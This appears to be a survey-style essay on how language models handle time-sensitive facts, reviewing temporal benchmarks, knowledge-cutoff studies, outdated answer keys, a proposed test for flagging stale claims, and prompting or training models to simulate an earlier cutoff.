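The early benchmarks mostly test whether a model can give the answer that was right on a certain date. TempLAMA, from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), consists of Wikidata facts with a word missing and a separate query for each year. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for..." for 2012 is Real Madrid. TimeQA, from *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021), is similar but supplies a text containing the answer, so it tests reading more than memory. Researchers still use TempLAMA to study how a year in the prompt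 affects a model's recall, most recently in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026).

Other benchmarks test whether a model knows the current answer. *StreamingQA* (2022) measured how well models adapt to new knowledge over time, and found that both further training and retrieval helped. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions such as "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" In 2023 the answer was Dorfromantik. Without search, the best model in April 2023 got 32% right under strict scoring.

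A third kind tests reasoning about dates and order. In one question from *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024), a driving licence expires on 18 May 2017 and can be renewed 117 days in advance, and the model has to work out the earliest renewal date (21 January). Other questions replace real names with labels such as E5 so that models can't answer from memory. Given a dated list of Chelsea's football coaches, Gemini Advanced correctly named the one before Pochettino, but it got the same question wrong when labels replaced the names. A newer benchmark, *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 38,522 questions based on Wikipedia facts, news and dialogues.

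A high score on date arithmetic is very weak evidence that a model will treat a stale claim as doubtful. The licence question contains everything needed to answer it, and none of that information can go out of date. To handle a stale claim, a model has to take into account that its training data is old and that this kind of fact tends to change. It could correctly calculate that November 2026 is 18 months after May 2025 and still name the minister of May 2025 as the current one.

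Gains on one temporal benchmark may not carry over to a similar one. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on parts of two benchmarks. Scores on the part used for training rose by 7 to 23 percentage points, but scores on the same kind of task in the other benchmark changed by −3 to +1 points.

### Whether models volunteer a warning

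FreshQA's strict scoring can't measure whether a model warns about the right facts. Graders accepted an answer beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff" only if the fact clearly hadn't changed. An unnecessary warning therefore didn't lower a correct answer's score, and an outdated answer scored zero with or without one. The scoring is still reasonable for measuring correct answers.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, looked at warnings directly. They had 19 models judge Chinese news claims and rumours, and then examined the explanations that 11 of the models gave. Average accuracy was 77% on claims from before a model's cutoff and 70% on later ones. In a sample of 200 time-sensitive items per model, 75% of the explanations contradicted the facts, for example by naming Joe Biden as the current president. (The sample appears in an analysis of flawed explanations, so the rate for all time-sensitive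 claims may be lower.)

The models mentioned their cutoffs less than 30% of the time on average, though Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time. Guo and colleagues treat the low average as a fault, but they measured it on claims from before the cutoff. Many of those claims had presumably not changed, so a model that always mentioned its cutoff would have flagged many of them needlessly. Yi-large's rate is about what a model that flags everything would produce.

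A more recent study, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares what models know with what they say they know. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about American inflation, share prices and interest rates from 1999 to 2026. In one version, each value appeared in two answer options, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. They also estimated when each model's knowledge ended by finding the quarter in which its accuracy fell towards chance (about 27%).

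| Model | Denied knowing facts from before its knowledge ended | Accuracy on those denied facts | Denied knowing later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% |

GPT-5 correctly never claimed to know a fact from after its knowledge cutoff. But it also denied knowing nearly half of the earlier facts, even though it could pick the right value for three quarters of those. Some of these denials are reasonable, since recognising a share price among four options is easier than recalling it. Llama was overconfident and claimed to know 22% of the later facts when it was guessing.

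Qian and colleagues gave the models a way to indicate that they had no answer. Nobody does this in an ordinary conversation, so the results don't show how often a model would give a warning unprompted. The results also concern past figures, which stay true once published. A model may identify exactly where its knowledge ends and still fail to account for the possibility that a minister has since resigned.

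### Answer keys that have gone out of date

A benchmark's reference answers can be outdated. Jiang and colleagues searched for such answers in five popular test sets. One set, SelfAware, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model gets the point for that outdated answer and loses it for correctly answering "India".

Jiang and colleagues ran eight models, released between July 2023 and September 2024, on the time-sensitive questions. They counted how often a model's answer matched the current fact but not the reference answer. GPT-4o mini had the most current knowledge of the eight, and on four of the five sets it also lost the most points for such answers. The table gives its results converted to shares of each complete test set, since most questions in these sets are not time-sensitive.

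| Test set | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated reference answers, share of full set | Points GPT-4o mini lost for being current |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 8.8% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 7.2% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 3.2% | 2.5 |

A loss of 4.5 points can change the ranking of two similar models. On TruthfulQA, the older Llama 3 8B lost only 1.6 points, so the outdated answer key reduced GPT-4o mini's measured lead by almost three points.

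These losses are approximate, and some look wrong. If the Natural Questions figures are right, GPT-4o mini knew the new answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, yet it was right on only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall. The BoolQ figures are also inconsistent. If 64% of the time-sensitive reference answers were outdated and GPT-4o mini agreed with the current facts on 78% of the questions, it should have lost points on at least 42% of them, but the reported figure is 17%. A language model judged whether each pair of answers matched, and inconsistent judgements could explain both problems.

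Anyone testing for stale claims needs to check the answer key on the day of the test. *Set the Clock* (2024) describes a format that gives each answer a start date and an end date, so that a program can work out the right answer for any day. Vu and colleagues gave each FreshQA question a date for its next review.

### A test with changed and unchanged items

A reader could build a better test from four groups of items. Suppose the model's cutoff is the end of May 2026 and the test takes place in December.

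- **Overturned items.** These are claims that were correct in May and have changed since, such as a minister who has left office, a guideline that a newer one has replaced, or the statement that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis.
- **Matched items that did not change.** Each overturned item needs a partner of the same kind and prominence. A minister who resigned in September could go with one who took office in the same year and is still there. The group should also include stable claims, such as boiling points.
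- **Pending items.** These were undecided in May and still are, such as P versus NP or a trial that has not reported.
- **Reports of change.** The tester tells the model that a claim has changed. Half of the reports are true and half are false, with the same amount of detail in each, so that the wording doesn't give the false ones away.

Some of the material already exists. LLMLagBench's method can locate a model's cutoff, and *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for financial knowledge, with 200 questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. The dataset in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* has both facts that changed after a cutoff and facts that didn't, and EverGreenQA has questions with lasting answers.

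The tester should first confirm that the model knows the old answer, for instance by asking who held the office in May 2026. If it doesn't, a wrong answer about the present isn't a stale claim. *FutureBench* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its 3,629 items come from before and after the tested models' cutoffs, and it first asks each question without supporting text to find out what the model can already answer. It also leaves out events from May to October 2024, which is sensible because models know less about events near their cutoffs.

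The questions should resemble what people normally type, with no hint that the answer may have changed and no "I don't know" option. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated fewer facts when they turned a claim into a question, so a test that uses only claims or only questions may give misleading results.

Without search, no model can reliably tell which of two ministers has resigned since its training. The sensible response is to give each name with a date, but the test will count the date on the minister who stayed as a false flag. The tester should report false flags on stable claims separately, because a model could have avoided those. Results on reports of change should be separated in the same way. Without search, a model can fairly be expected to reject a false report that a physical constant has changed, but not a false report that a minister has resigned. With search, it should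 get all of these right.

Four measures cover most of what matters:

- **Stale claims asserted:** overturned items on which the model gives the old answer without a flag.
- **False flags:** unchanged items on which it adds a flag.
- **Correct updates:** true reports of change that it accepts.
- **False updates:** false reports of change that it accepts.

A refusal should count as a flag, because otherwise a model that refused every question would score perfectly on the first two measures. A general caveat at the end of an answer should count as a flag on every claim in it. For pending items, "open as of May 2026" is a correct answer, and the tester should count invented results separately.

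The table shows how four imaginary models would score with 100 items for each measure. The flagging score is the percentage of overturned items on which the model avoids asserting a stale claim, minus the percentage of unchanged items it flags. The updating score is the percentage of true reports it accepts, minus the percentage of false reports it accepts.

| Model | Stale claims asserted | False flags | Correct updates | False updates | Flagging score | Updating score |
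|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything, accepts every report | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing, rejects every report | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decides at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminates | 20 | 10 | 85 | 8 | 70 | 77 |

A model scores zero if its flags are unrelated to what has changed, which includes flagging everything or flagging nothing. A model that flags everything would look perfect on a test with only overturned items, as would a model that flags nothing on a test with only unchanged items.

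The two scores treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but for a drug dose, a stale claim is the worse error. Someone testing medical answers should report them separately and give stale claims more weight. Changed items also make up a far larger share of the test than of normal use, so a model's flags will be right less often in practice.

A hundred items per group are enough to separate good models from bad ones but not to rank similar ones, because at that size a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six points. The test also goes out of date, since unchanged items may later change and a newer model may have learned all the changes in training. The tester therefore needs new items for each new cutoff.

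### Simulating an earlier cutoff

Waiting for facts to change after a model's cutoff is slow. A possible shortcut is to tell a current model that its knowledge ends in, say, 2018, and use the many changes since then as test items. Researchers have studied such instructions mainly to test whether models can forecast events without using what they know of the outcome.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the instruction on three models with three sets of questions. When a question asked directly about a later fact, the instruction changed the model's answer in about 82.5% of cases. When a question asked about a word that had since changed meaning, it moved the model's definition towards the older meaning in about 70% of cases. When a later event affected the answer only indirectly, it changed the answer in about 19% of cases. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer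 that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned, but a model that uses later information about the pandemic will answer 2021. Two models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can instead make it do worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that it cut GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the model wrote down later facts as it reasoned and then used them. Asking it to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date raised the rate to 66%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic instruction and measure of success, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the original study and 57%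 in this one, which kept only questions that every model could answer normally.

Telling a model to answer as if on a past date doesn't remove its knowledge of later events, even when the instruction seems to work. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Asked to answer as if at the end of 2020 and predict Intel's share price for January 2021, it denied knowing the price but chose the correct value, $55.51.

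A prompt can't remove knowledge because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training doesn't store facts with dates, so a model has no simple way to set aside everything after 2018. Later events have also affected many associations that aren't directly about them. For example, the Tokyo Olympics are associated with 2021 because of the pandemic.

The wording and placement of the instruction also matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that fewer later facts appeared in answers when the instruction was "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when it was "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Both instructions worked better before the question than after it. They also measured how often newer models gave an event's real outcome when told to pretend the date was shortly before the event.

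| Model | One day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% |

Ding and colleagues count every correct answer as a leak, but some outcomes are easy to guess the day before. Such guesses may explain part of the steep fall in the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Gemini's rate barely changes with the date, which looks more like memory than guessing.

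Training can do more than prompting. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 critique sample answers, pointing out any fact from after the cutoff and judging whether each answer was acceptable, then trained two small Qwen models on the critiques. The smaller model's leak rate on questions about events fell from 77% to under 1%, compared with 36% when they trained it on correct answers instead. On longer, Wikipedia-style descriptions, the share of claims that leaked fell only from 22% to 14%, while accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. The second result is more convincing because the researchers report no accuracy for the event questions, where a model could avoid every leak by declining to answer.

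Flagging a stale claim also requires a model to connect facts with dates, so this kind of training might help. But the study covers only suppressing later facts, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained this way gives better warnings about its real cutoff.

A simulated cutoff would distort the test described above in two ways. Later knowledge would leak into the answers, so the model would assert fewer stale claims than it does in real use. An instruction about the cutoff also indicates that the model's knowledge is limited, so the model would probably flag more claims than it would without the instruction.

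Models trained only on text from before a certain date would avoid both problems, but the ones available are too weak. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the models' accuracy was close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

An older model that is still in service is a better choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, so by December 2026 a tester had 22 months of real changes to draw on. But the results would apply to that model, and a newer one might flag claims quite differently.
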